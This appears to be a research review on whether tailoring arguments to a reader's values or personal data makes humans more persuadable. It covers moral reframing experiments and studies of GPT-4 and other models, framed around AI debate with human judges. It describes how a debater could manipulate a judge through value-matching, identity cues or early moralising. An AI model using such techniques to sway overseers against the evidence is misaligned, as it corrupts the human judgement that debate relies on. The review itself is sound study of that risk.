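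*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains that in a balanced experiment the difference between two effects has twice the standard error of a single effect. Detecting that difference as reliably as a single effect therefore takes four times as much data if the two are the same size, and sixteen times as much if the difference is half as large. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* adds that such differences are often modest. Detecting a differential gain of two points would take about 29,000 verdicts per arm. In the detective-story study, 72 people judged debates without tricks and 297 judged debates with them. Even if Liu and colleagues had separated the results by which side was telling the truth, they could have reliably detected only a differential gain of at least about 37 points.

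All these figures assume that verdicts are independent, which is rarely true when many people judge the same question. In the detective-story debates, 72% of verdicts were right on the easiest story and 29% on the hardest. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times larger, and an experiment would need nine times as many observations to compensate. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, also warns against treating repeated samples as independent.

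Using the same questions in every arm lets researchers compare accuracy question by question, which cuts the variance by a third in one of Miller's examples. Recruiting more judges for each question helps only up to a point, because the differences between questions remain. In another example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, extra answers per question can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

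Language models could supply this many verdicts cheaply, if they respond to tailoring as people do. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, language models playing personas agreed with human judges' verdicts about two thirds of the time.

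## Whether value-matched arguments persuade people who would normally object

An honest debater with an unwelcome answer has to persuade a judge who would rather reject it. Political psychologists have spent more than a decade studying a similar problem, how to win conservatives over to liberal policies and liberals over to conservative ones. Their main technique, moral reframing, often has a modest effect, but in nearly all the experiments people read only one side of the argument.

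### Moral foundations and how to measure them

Researchers usually use moral foundations theory to choose which values to appeal to. The theory sorts moral concerns into five groups: care (preventing suffering), fairness (equality and discrimination), loyalty (putting one's own group first), authority (respecting tradition and rank), and sanctity or purity (keeping sacred or clean things from contamination). American liberals tend to rate care and fairness well above the rest, while conservatives give all five similar weight. Jansson and Strimling (2025) measured this on a scale from 0 to 5 in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. Liberals averaged 3.7 for care and fairness and 1.8 for the other three, while conservatives averaged 3.2 and 2.9, respectively.

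These scores come from a questionnaire that asks people how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and the results can change with the way researchers ask. In one sample of about 280 Americans, the weight people gave to fairness correlated at −0.53 with conservatism on the questionnaire, but at only −0.24 when the same people ranked the five foundations by importance.

Researchers also disagree about a more basic question, which is what the questionnaire measures. According to *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, people's answers depend on which group a question concerns, so part of the apparent difference in values may reflect conflict between political groups. Someone who cares little about loyalty to the nation might care strongly about loyalty to a trade union. Jansson and Strimling add that nobody has settled whether people choose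 their politics to suit their moral foundations or adjust their foundations to suit their politics.

The dispute matters to a debater because a judge's profile is more likely to include their politics than their moral values. If the moral foundations partly reflect group conflict, an appeal to loyalty may work by suggesting whose side the speaker is on. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019), a review of the field, describes an experiment by Wolsko and colleagues that fits this explanation. Environmental messages framed in conservative values persuaded conservatives largely because readers thought the messages came from a fellow conservative.

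### Arguing from the other side's values

Environmental campaigners usually talk about harm. In experiments published in 2013, Feinberg and Willer tried an argument based on purity instead, describing pollution as dirty and disgusting. Conservatives who read it expressed more concern for the environment and more support for environmental laws than those who read about harm. The argument seemed to work through disgust, which readers reported feeling afterwards.

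Two years later the same researchers tested whether advocates reframe their arguments without prompting. They asked 93 liberals who favoured same-sex marriage to each write a few sentences that would convince conservatives, with a chance to win $50 if the argument worked. Of them, 74% appealed to care or fairness and only 9% to loyalty, authority or purity. One third attacked a conservative value, for instance by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. When 84 conservatives wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language of the United States, 70% appealed to conservative values and 8% to liberal ones.

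Most people could tell that the reframed argument was more persuasive than the usual one when they saw both, though some still would not have used it. Human advocates may therefore miss much of the possible gain from tailoring. Training a system to win debates would reward it for finding that gain.

Feinberg and Willer then ran four experiments in which each person read a short opinion article, chosen at random, and rated their support for the policy from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher support was after the reframed article among readers who would normally oppose the policy because of their politics.

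| Policy and number of readers | Readers | Reframed article | Comparison article | Gain in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare, the 2010 US health insurance law (258) | Conservatives | Uninsured people spread disease (purity) | Health care is a right (fairness) | 0.38 |
| High military spending (306) | Liberals | The military helps disadvantaged people escape poverty (fairness) | The military unites a great nation (loyalty and authority) | 0.52 |
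| Same-sex marriage (261) | Conservatives | Gay couples are patriotic Americans (loyalty) | All citizens deserve equal treatment (fairness) | 0.58 |
| Same-sex marriage (same experiment) | Conservatives | Gay couples are patriotic Americans (loyalty) | A history of skiing | 0.52 |
| Official English (278) | Liberals | A shared language protects immigrants from discrimination (fairness) | A history of neckties | 0.42 |

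The purity article also raised conservatives' support for universal health care in general, by 0.26 points, but that result was not quite statistically significant.

The loyalty article on marriage must have raised conservatives' support, rather than the fairness article lowering it, because conservatives who read the fairness article ended up no more opposed than those who read about skiing. The loyalty article seems to have worked by changing what readers thought the policy stood for. Liberals who read that the military helps disadvantaged people were more likely to see it as an institution that makes society fairer, and this accounted for much of their extra support. Kahan's free-market readers, who took global warming more seriously after reading about geoengineering, may have responded similarly.

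The analysis estimated the effect on a "conservative" as the effect for a reader one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, and these samples leaned left. On the seven-point ideology scale, where 4 is moderate, that reader was at about 4.7 in the health care experiment and 4.9 in the marriage experiment. The "liberals" in the other two experiments were at about 1.9 and 2.0. The results therefore show that reframing can move committed liberals and people slightly right of centre, but they are weaker evidence about judges with strong conservative convictions.

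Matching did little for policies that readers already liked. Conservatives supported military spending equally whether the article appealed to loyalty and authority or to fairness. Neither article on same-sex marriage changed liberals' support for it compared with the article about skiing. Optimists about tailoring expect this pattern, in which tailoring helps the side arguing for the unwelcome answer. However, liberals' support for same-sex marriage already averaged about 4.5 out of 5, which left little room to rise. A judge who only leans towards an answer has more room to move, so tailoring might help a welcome answer too.

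### Turning people against their own candidate

Reframing can also weaken support for something the audience likes. Völkel and Feinberg (2016), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, showed 397 Americans one of two messages against Donald Trump ten weeks before the 2016 election. The loyalty message was that he had dodged the draft during the Vietnam War, and the fairness message was that he discriminated against Muslims. Conservatives who read the loyalty message rated their likelihood of voting for him about 19 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the fairness message.

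This is a large difference, but the experiment had no neutral message, so it doesn't show how far either attack moved people from their original views. The messages also made different accusations, so the researchers tailored the evidence as well as the values. A conservative reader may have minded draft-dodging more because it was news to them, or because it seemed a worse offense.

A second experiment tested messages against Hillary Clinton on 392 people. The researchers expected liberals to respond more to an attack on her fairness. The journal version of *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports weaker results. The predicted difference between liberals and conservatives was not significant on two measures of support and was marginally significant on the third. Conservatives, whose reaction the researchers had not predicted, seemed to respond more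 to the message about loyalty.

Later work on economic policy separated an argument's values from its content much better. In *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023) described a fictional Democrat running for president in 2020. They varied how progressive the candidate's economic policies were, and separately whether the candidate justified them by equality and social justice or by patriotism, family and tradition. More than 4,100 people took part across two experiments, and the second was preregistered and used a nationally representative sample.

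Among conservatives, the patriotic version raised support by 13 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Support also rose among moderates, by about 5 and 4 points, and did not fall significantly among liberals. The first experiment included a candidate who mentioned no values. Conservatives liked this candidate about as much as the one who talked about equality, so the patriotic language itself increased their support. Making the policies more or less progressive had a small effect in the first experiment and no clear effect in the second. How the candidate talked about the platform therefore mattered at least as much as what was in it, which would be a problem in a debate judge.

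Voelkel and colleagues also asked people to choose between their Democratic candidate and Trump. In the second experiment, the patriotic version multiplied the odds of choosing the Democrat by about 1.5 across the whole sample. That is a gain of about 0.39 in log-odds, close to the 0.37 from the rhetorical tricks in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates. But this measure did not show a larger gain among conservatives than among others. Trump was also only an option on the ballot and made no argument in reply.

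Real candidates rarely use value-matched arguments. The researchers analysed 144 presidential debates held since 2000 and found that progressive candidates appealed to patriotism, tradition and similar values less than conservatives did.

A debater can try to match arguments to a judge's values without already having a profile of the judge. Feinberg and Willer describe a field experiment by Kalla, Levine and Broockman in which canvassers went door to door arguing for abortion rights. The canvassers got each resident to talk about a moral value early in the conversation, and their case was persuasive when they framed it in terms of that value. A debater who can draw the judge into conversation might do the same within a few turns.

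### Does matching beat a good ordinary argument?

Most of these experiments compare an argument based on the audience's values with one based on the other side's values. A harder and better test would compare the tailored argument with the best untailored one. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives, including their moral values. The average correlation between matching and persuasion was 0.20, so matching explained about 4% of the variation in how people responded. The effects varied widely and were largest when the comparison message conflicted with the audience's motives. Some of the apparent benefit of tailoring therefore comes from comparing it with a message the audience was bound to dislike.

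An experiment by Jansson and Strimling comes closer to the right comparison. They asked 375 Americans for their opinions on nine moral issues, on a scale from −100 to 100, and asked again a week later. Before answering the second time, some people read a few sentences that used care or fairness to argue for each position. Others read arguments based on loyalty, authority or purity, and a control group read nothing.

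Among liberals, the care and fairness arguments raised agreement by about 9 points relative to the control group, while the loyalty, authority and purity arguments had no significant effect. Among conservatives, the care and fairness arguments raised agreement by about 9 points and the loyalty, authority and purity arguments by about 8. Arguments matched to conservatives' values therefore persuaded them no more than the care and fairness arguments, which worked on both groups.

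If this is right, a debater who knows nothing about the judge should argue from care or fairness, and would gain little by learning that the judge is conservative. Nor would it help much to learn that the judge is liberal, because the best untailored argument already suits liberals. This supports the view that tailoring matters little, at least when a debater knows only whether the judge is on the left or the right.

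The result is hard to reconcile with the marriage experiment, in which an argument from fairness did not persuade conservatives. Conservatives had probably heard that argument many times and may have been tired of it. Jansson and Strimling also averaged over nine issues, and their results for single issues were too noisy to compare with Feinberg and Willer's.

Feinberg and Willer list three other studies that found inconsistent evidence of reframing effects, and suggest that some messages may not have tied the policy firmly enough to the value. One of these, by Day and colleagues, used single-sentence messages. They moved conservatives towards both liberal and conservative positions but moved liberals only towards liberal ones, whichever values the messages used. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, appeals to different moral foundations changed liberals'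 support for AI but not conservatives'.

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) report the most informative failure of value matching in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*. They predicted that arguments against crime-surveillance technology would work best when they matched the reader's own moral concerns. People who worried about harm would respond most to an argument about harm, and people who worried about liberty to one about liberty. They found no such pattern among 2,151 participants, at least seven times as many as in any of Feinberg and Willer's experiments on readers. Every argument, including a non-moral one about the technology's cost and inefficiency, worked on every kind of reader. However, the technology was fairly new, and people may be less particular about the arguments they accept on subjects where their party has no settled position.

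### Actions and hardened convictions

Most reframing studies ask people for their opinions immediately after reading. Only a few have measured what people do afterwards, such as signing a petition, giving to charity or recycling. The broadest recent evidence on behaviour is *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis by Xu, Mulder and colleagues. It covers any message that invokes a moral obligation, so most of its evidence is not about tailoring an unwelcome position to a resistant audience.

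The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026) found that moral appeals had a small positive effect on behaviour. They worked better when they stressed the wrong done by not acting and when they mentioned that other people already comply, and worse when the language was pushy. The researchers found no condition in which the average effect was negative. In another meta-analysis, of more than 400 studies, Frohly and colleagues also found a small average effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the messages significantly backfired in 12% of studies. These findings are compatible, since an average can be positive even when some messages do damage. In Frohly and colleagues' analysis, reminders that gave information about consequences were especially effective, which fits the view that people respond mainly to facts.

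The shortage of behavioural evidence matters less for debate than for a public health campaign, because a verdict is a stated opinion. The judge gives it minutes after hearing the arguments, so even a short-lived change of mind can decide a debate.

Moral arguments can also make people see an issue in more moral terms and compromise less, which could matter more to debaters. Across three experiments on surveillance and hiring algorithms, Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that moral and practical arguments were about equally persuasive. But moral arguments made people see the issue as more of a moral one, by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, while practical arguments about cost made it seem slightly less so. In the third experiment, people who had read a moral argument conceded less in a bargaining game played for real money and were more willing to back a politician who refused to compromise.

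A debater who speaks first and turns a factual question into a moral one might therefore make the judge less willing to listen to the reply. These experiments didn't test this, because nobody in them heard a reply. The effect would help whichever side moralised first, honest or not. The results also suggest that an honest debater facing a judge with strong convictions could leave moral values out and talk about practical consequences. In these experiments, practical arguments persuaded people about as well as moral ones and left their convictions slightly weaker.

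### When both sides frame the question

Political scientists have tested what happens when people hear competing frames, as they would in a debate. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that framing experiments usually presented only one side of a political argument. They asked Americans about government spending on the poor. Some heard that spending gives poor people a chance to get ahead, some heard that it means higher taxes, and some heard both. The researchers ran a similar experiment about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally, setting free speech against public safety. People who heard a single frame tended to move towards it, while those who heard both were more likely to take the side that fitted their existing political principles.

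Sniderman and Theriault's respondents fell back on their principles when they heard competing framings. This appears to support the optimist's claim that tailoring cancels out, but not the hope that the judge would then choose on the evidence. If judges respond the same way, their identity will influence them as much as it would have if neither debater had tailored the arguments. An honest debater with an unwelcome answer would then lose any persuasive gain from reframing.

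The two frames in their experiments appealed to different values, so a respondent who cared more about opportunity than about taxes had an easy choice. But in a tailored debate, two debaters who know the same judge would probably both appeal to the value that the judge holds most strongly. In the debate about cloth masks, for example, both sides could appeal to self-reliance. The judge's values would then be less help in choosing between them, and the evidence might count for more.

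Frames also differ in strength. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, had people rate how persuasive various arguments were, then gave other participants combinations of strong and weak arguments about a plan to limit urban growth and a hate group's right to rally. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out. A strong argument usually beat a weak one, and repeating the weak one did little to help. A weak argument could even push people away from the side it supported when they heard it alongside a strong opposing one.

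So two debaters who both tailor may gain unequally even if they have the same information about the judge. If one answer supports a strong appeal and the other only a strained one, the first side gains more, and the second might do better not to tailor at all. Chong and Druckman measured strength by what people found convincing. In *Framing Theory*, their review from the same year, they warned that a strong frame may rest on exaggerations or lies. Their results therefore don't show whether the true or the false answer would usually have the stronger frame.

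Who makes an argument can matter as much as what they say. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) studied what about 1,500 American adults thought of vaccinating schoolgirls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. People who favour traditional hierarchy and individual freedom tended to see the vaccine as riskier than people who favour equality and community did.

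Reading balanced arguments for and against compulsory vaccination with no author attached widened the gap between the groups, compared with reading no arguments. Other participants read the arguments attributed to invented experts, whose photographs and publications suggested their values. The gap grew wider still when each expert took the side that people with those values would be expected to take. It narrowed when the experts swapped sides, so that participants read the unwelcome argument from someone like themselves and the welcome one from someone unlike them. The gap was also much smaller when both sides had experts with varied values.

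The results with unattributed arguments show that people's loyalties can still sway them after they hear both sides. The results with attributed arguments suggest that a debater defending an unwelcome answer can gain a lot by sounding like a member of the judge's group, especially if the opponent sounds like an outsider. If both debaters adopt the judge's identity, the judge can't use it to choose between them. The closest condition to this in the experiment, with varied experts on both sides, reduced polarisation.

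This may not apply to AI debate, because participants believed they were reading the views of human experts. A judge who knows that both debaters are machines may not care which church or town they seem to come from. A narrower gap between groups also doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because the gap can narrow when one group moves towards the evidence or when the other moves away from it.

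### Unwelcome policies and unwelcome facts

Nearly all the issues in this research are questions of policy or preference, such as military spending, official English or the choice of a president, and have no factually correct answer. The experiments show that a skilled writer can make an unwelcome position more acceptable, but they cannot show that this helps people reach the truth.

A few results do concern factual beliefs. In Feinberg and Willer's 2013 research, the article about disgusting pollution also increased conservatives' belief in climate change. That belief is correct, but the filthiness of pollution is almost no evidence that the climate is warming. If an appeal to purity can strengthen a true belief without giving evidence for it, a similar appeal could presumably strengthen false beliefs too.

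Research on face masks comes closest to the kind of question an AI debate might settle. Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, showed each of 597 American conservatives one of five short videos. The videos gave scientific information about masks, appealed to loyalty to community and country, appealed to personal liberty, combined all three, or, as a control, did not discuss the benefits of masks. Participants then answered sixteen questions about masks, some of them factual, such as how well a mask protects the wearer.

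Conservatives who saw the loyalty video had less hostile beliefs about masks than those who saw the control video, both immediately and a week later. The science and liberty videos had no significant effect. The researchers compared each video only with the control, so these results don't prove that the loyalty video worked better than the other two. The tests planned in advance found no change in how often people wore masks. A later analysis that accounted for how much people liked the videos found that those who saw the loyalty video wore masks more often around family and friends.

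The liberty video argued that masks protect freedom because they help people avoid lockdowns. Liberty seemed an obvious value to appeal to because, in an earlier survey by Kaplan and colleagues, the most common reason conservatives gave for not wearing a mask was that it was their choice, which 35% of them selected compared with 3% of liberals. The researchers suggest that the video failed because viewers first had to accept that masks work, which they doubted. An honest debater who appeals to self-reliance in a debate about cloth masks could have the same problem if the appeal depends on a fact that the judge disputes.

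The loyalty video moved people towards a true belief, but the experiment didn't test whether an appeal to loyalty could move them as far towards a false one. To test that, it would have needed to show the same audience a video that used loyalty to argue against masks, perhaps by saying that their community doesn't hide its faces from its neighbours.

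## How much language models gain from knowing their reader

Psychologists write morally reframed messages for whole groups, such as conservatives or liberals. A language model can write a separate argument for each reader at almost no cost, using whatever information it has about that person. Researchers have mostly tested how much this helps by trying to change people's opinions on public policy. Their estimates range from no effect to a tripling of the odds of persuasion. The best-known figure, an 81% increase in the odds, comes from comparing a model that had information about its reader with a human who had none.

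### GPT-4 against a human opponent

That figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of 900 Americans in short online debates. Each participant filled in a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The researchers then paired them with another participant or with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the experiment began in 2023, and assigned each side a position on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The two positions were always opposed. Half of the time, the opponent could see the participant's survey answers, and GPT-4 had instructions to use them to be more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which consisted of an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion.

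When GPT-4 had the survey answers, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who had no data. If a human opponent had a 50% chance of bringing someone to at least 4 on the five-point scale (odds of 1), GPT-4 would have a 64% chance (odds of 1.81). The study's other headline figure, that GPT-4 was more persuasive "64.4% of the time", is the same result converted from odds to a probability (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). That figure excludes cases where the human and GPT-4 were equally persuasive, and it does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of people. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's average advantage was about a third of a point on the scale.

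Both figures combine the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%.

The original article called that increase statistically significant. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) traced that finding to a calculation error. The corrected 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease in the odds to a 127.6% increase. The two groups, with 150 debates each, were too small to show whether knowing the reader did nothing for GPT-4 or doubled its odds. Human debaters gained nothing measurable from the same data about the reader, though they had only a few minutes to use it.

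*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) attributes the 81.2% to personal data alone, citing it as the gain over a persuader without such data. It treats the value of personalization as settled, so its experiment personalizes every persuasive text and cannot check the gain.

Salvi and colleagues' participants also differed from debate judges in having a side to argue. In every condition except GPT-4 with data, they tended to finish more attached to that side. On the topics where Americans hold the strongest opinions, GPT-4's advantage over a human was not statistically significant, even with the data. A judge's identity probably matters most on these topics.

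### Larger trials, smaller gains

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used a much larger sample and a stricter comparison. They had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. For some readers, they gave the model one to nine facts about the person, such as age, religion, occupation or party, and told it to choose arguments, tone and style to suit them. For others, they gave it no facts and told it only to be as persuasive as possible. In both cases they told it that it was an expert in political persuasion, so the untailored messages were also a serious attempt to persuade.

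Compared with people who read nothing, readers of the tailored messages moved 4.8 percentage points towards the position, and readers of the untailored messages moved 6.2. The difference was not significant overall, but the tailored messages did significantly worse on two of the issues. On sanctions against China, tailored messages moved readers 7.3 points and untailored ones 11.9. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the reader worked no better than giving it one.

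Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same arguments for a policy may work best for most people. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or have written for a stereotype that few real readers fit. Readers hardly noticed the tailoring. Those who received a tailored message were only about four points more likely to say it would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

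They also warned that a different model or prompt might do better, and that personal data might help more in a conversation than in a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities in three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Most participants discussed an issue with one of 19 language models, typically for about nine minutes.

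The researchers personalized these conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. They also trained models on earlier conversations that included this information along with facts such as age, ideology and party. Finally, they used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, to pick the best of 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn. The reward model was given the same information about the person.

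Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval: 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three methods added more than one point. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization contributed about a twentieth of the total. The table compares this with other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
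|---|---|
| Giving the model data about the reader | 0.43 |
| Picking replies with a reward model, for models their developers had already refined | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a reward model, for open models with only basic chat training | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
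| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Telling the models to use facts added about five times as much persuasion as giving them data about the reader, but it also made their claims less accurate. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. By that measure, knowing the reader added as much persuasion as one or two more claims. This fits the view that tailoring matters little.

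Hackenburg and colleagues also told some models to use moral reframing, and these were significantly less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing may still beat an argument built on the other side's values, the comparison most psychologists have made. But a debater that uses its limited words to appeal to the judge's values instead of presenting evidence may be less persuasive as a result. The models often had to guess the reader's values, so the study didn't test reframing at its best.

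In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored political messages over a generic one. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they found no clear advantage for interactive messages either.

### Personality, and messages that people rate highly

Studies that match messages to personality have been more favourable to tailoring. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report four studies with 1,788 participants in which messages personalized by ChatGPT were more influential than non-personalized ones. The messages ranged from consumer advertisements to appeals for action on climate change, and were matched to personality traits, political ideology or moral foundations. A single short prompt naming the trait was enough to personalize a message.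 Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also concluded that political advertisements were more persuasive when tailored to personality.

Teeny and Matz wrote to the journal that published Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment to warn against treating the result as proof that AI can't make personalized persuasion work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed, and repeated that their result might be a lower bound. The dispute is therefore narrow. Age, party and occupation did little to make a political message more persuasive, but a personality profile might do more, and none of the large political trials gave the model such a profile.

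Advertising research has not settled how much a language model gains from knowing its reader. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose between personality-matched advertisements by a language model and by human experts, and picked the model's about half the time (51.1%). In a second experiment, the model and the experts instead used general principles of persuasion, such as citing an authority or saying that many other people agree, and people picked the model's advertisements 59.1% of the time. A model can evidently write well without knowing its reader, but neither experiment compared tailored with untailored advertisements.

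*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of the seven studies, by Salvi and colleagues, involved personalization, so the average doesn't measure how much personalization helps.

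Some researchers ask people how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring whether it changes their minds. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had an open model from 2023 write replies to toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. They tried 36 combinations of training and background information, including the preceding messages in the thread and the commenter's previous posts. Crowd workers rated the replies higher with a few simple combinations of conversation and user history, and lower with several other combinations.

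The people who rated these replies were not the people the model had tailored them to. A bystander may admire how well a reply fits its recipient, but the recipient might find it intrusive. Cima and colleagues mention a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies tailored to the hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

### The cost of a wrong profile

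A debater may be wrong about who the judge is, particularly if it has to guess from the judge's questions. Two of the experiments deliberately gave the model a false profile. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages written for someone with different characteristics moved readers 3.1 points, half as much as the untailored messages did.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested how false reader profiles affect real donations. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, every participant read six social-media posts appealing for donations to cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone with the opposite characteristics.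 For example, an older, religious, conservative man would see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

In the first experiment, correct personalization raised no more money than the generic posts, and false personalization reduced donations. In the second, correct personalization raised more money, and false personalization did about as well as no personalization. The table gives the results of the second experiment.

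| Version of the post | Share of the bonus donated, all posts | Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts, rated from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 11.1% | 4.94 |
| Correctly personalized | 13.7% | 4.93 |
| Falsely personalized | 11.0% | 4.55 |

Readers' ratings didn't match their donations. They found GPT-4.5's generic and correctly personalized posts equally persuasive, yet correctly personalized posts raised more money overall. They disliked its falsely personalized posts, but false personalization raised about as much as generic appeals. How persuasive a judge finds a debater may therefore be a poor guide to whether tailoring changes the verdict.

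The model may also have contributed little to the extra donations. Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment, where tailoring had not helped. The human-written posts were new, and this time the writers addressed people like themselves. However, the analysis did not find that personalization worked differently for human and AI posts, and the change between experiments could be due to chance.

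A debater that tailors its argument gains g over its best untailored argument if its profile of the judge is correct, and loses l if the profile is wrong. If the profile is correct with probability p, tailoring helps on average only when p is greater than l / (g + l). The donations in the second experiment put g at 2.6 points and l at 0.1, so a debater should tailor even if it is usually wrong about the judge. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, even the correct profile did slightly worse than none, so on those results a debater should not tailor, however sure it is of the profile. Both debaters risk using a wrong profile, but the one that identifies the judge's values and identity more accurately will do so less often.

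### Sensors and memory

The largest effect in recent work comes from a model that received physiological data about its reader during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size at each turn, along with instructions to infer their state of mind and adjust its tone without mentioning the sensors.

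People moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations when the model had the sensor data and in 12 of 46 when it didn't. After accounting for each person's repeated conversations, the odds of moving were 3.2 times as high with the data (confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). Before the researchers revealed the sensing, participants also rated the model's persuasiveness 1.4 points higher, out of 7, when it had the data. This advantage fell to 0.3 points afterwards, but the data's effect on opinions did not clearly change.

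This result is striking, but it comes from a very small sample and may not depend on accurate readings. When Wei and colleagues removed the sensor data, they also removed the instructions to adapt. With both, the model asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could have been more persuasive whatever the participant was feeling. Giving the model another person's heart rate would have tested whether the readings had to be accurate, much as false profiles do in the other experiments. Sensor data also describes a person's state at that moment, not their loyalties, so it bears only indirectly on a judge's identity.

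A debater that argues before the same judge many times could build a more useful record. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory system for conversations in which an AI repeatedly tries to persuade the same kind of person. The system keeps separate records of what they discussed, how trusting and receptive the person currently seems, which strategies worked before, and what concessions the person made or accepted. A debater with such a record could repeat whatever had worked on this judge, without needing a theory of what conservatives or churchgoers value.

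A reader's familiarity with a model might also matter in itself. *Tailored to you* (2026), which examines the effects of personalized models over time, cites research in which personalization led users to see an AI more as a friend than as a tool. An experiment with one short conversation per person can't measure trust that takes weeks to develop. But in a debate, this trust would favour one side only if the judge could tell which debater they knew.

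### Why the estimates differ

The strength of the untailored argument probably explains part of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, which left room for perhaps one argument. They found that GPT-4's writing style differed little with and without personal data, and suspect that it used the data to choose which issues to raise. That choice matters much more in two sentences than in a long conversation, where a model can raise every good argument it has. Carro and colleagues' debates, which had short written turns, fall somewhere in between.

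A conversation also reveals things about the reader without a profile. In the British experiments, people told every model what they thought, so even a model with no personal data could answer their actual objections. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a profile adds to ordinary conversation, not the full gain from adapting to the reader. Such adaptation may also explain some of the advantage of conversations over single messages. But in Hackenburg and Margetts's study, GPT-4 wrote single messages with no replies to adapt to, and the profile still didn't help.

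What the model knows about its reader also matters. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review, separates identifying what someone is like from customizing a message to suit them. Demographic data may fail at the first step, because two people of the same age and party can care about very different things. But this can't fully explain the small effect in the British experiments, where the models had people's own reasons for their opinions. Those reasons should be more useful to a debater than a person's age, and possibly more than their personality.

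Better models might use the same information more effectively. The newest models in these trials date from early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave a profile to a reward model trained on tens of thousands of persuasive conversations, the gain still stayed below one point. But this reward model only selected among replies written by another model, and a model trained to write for a particular person might do better.

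### From opinions to verdicts

To estimate the gain from tailoring, an experiment must compare the same persuader with and without information about the reader, and measure whether people change their minds. This rules out the ratings of counterspeech, the comparisons between human and AI advertisements, and Salvi and colleagues' 81.2%, which is relative to a human baseline. Wei and colleagues' estimate is also unsuitable because they changed the model's instructions along with its data. The most useful estimates are the corrected 49% increase in GPT-4's odds and the 0.43 points from the British experiments.

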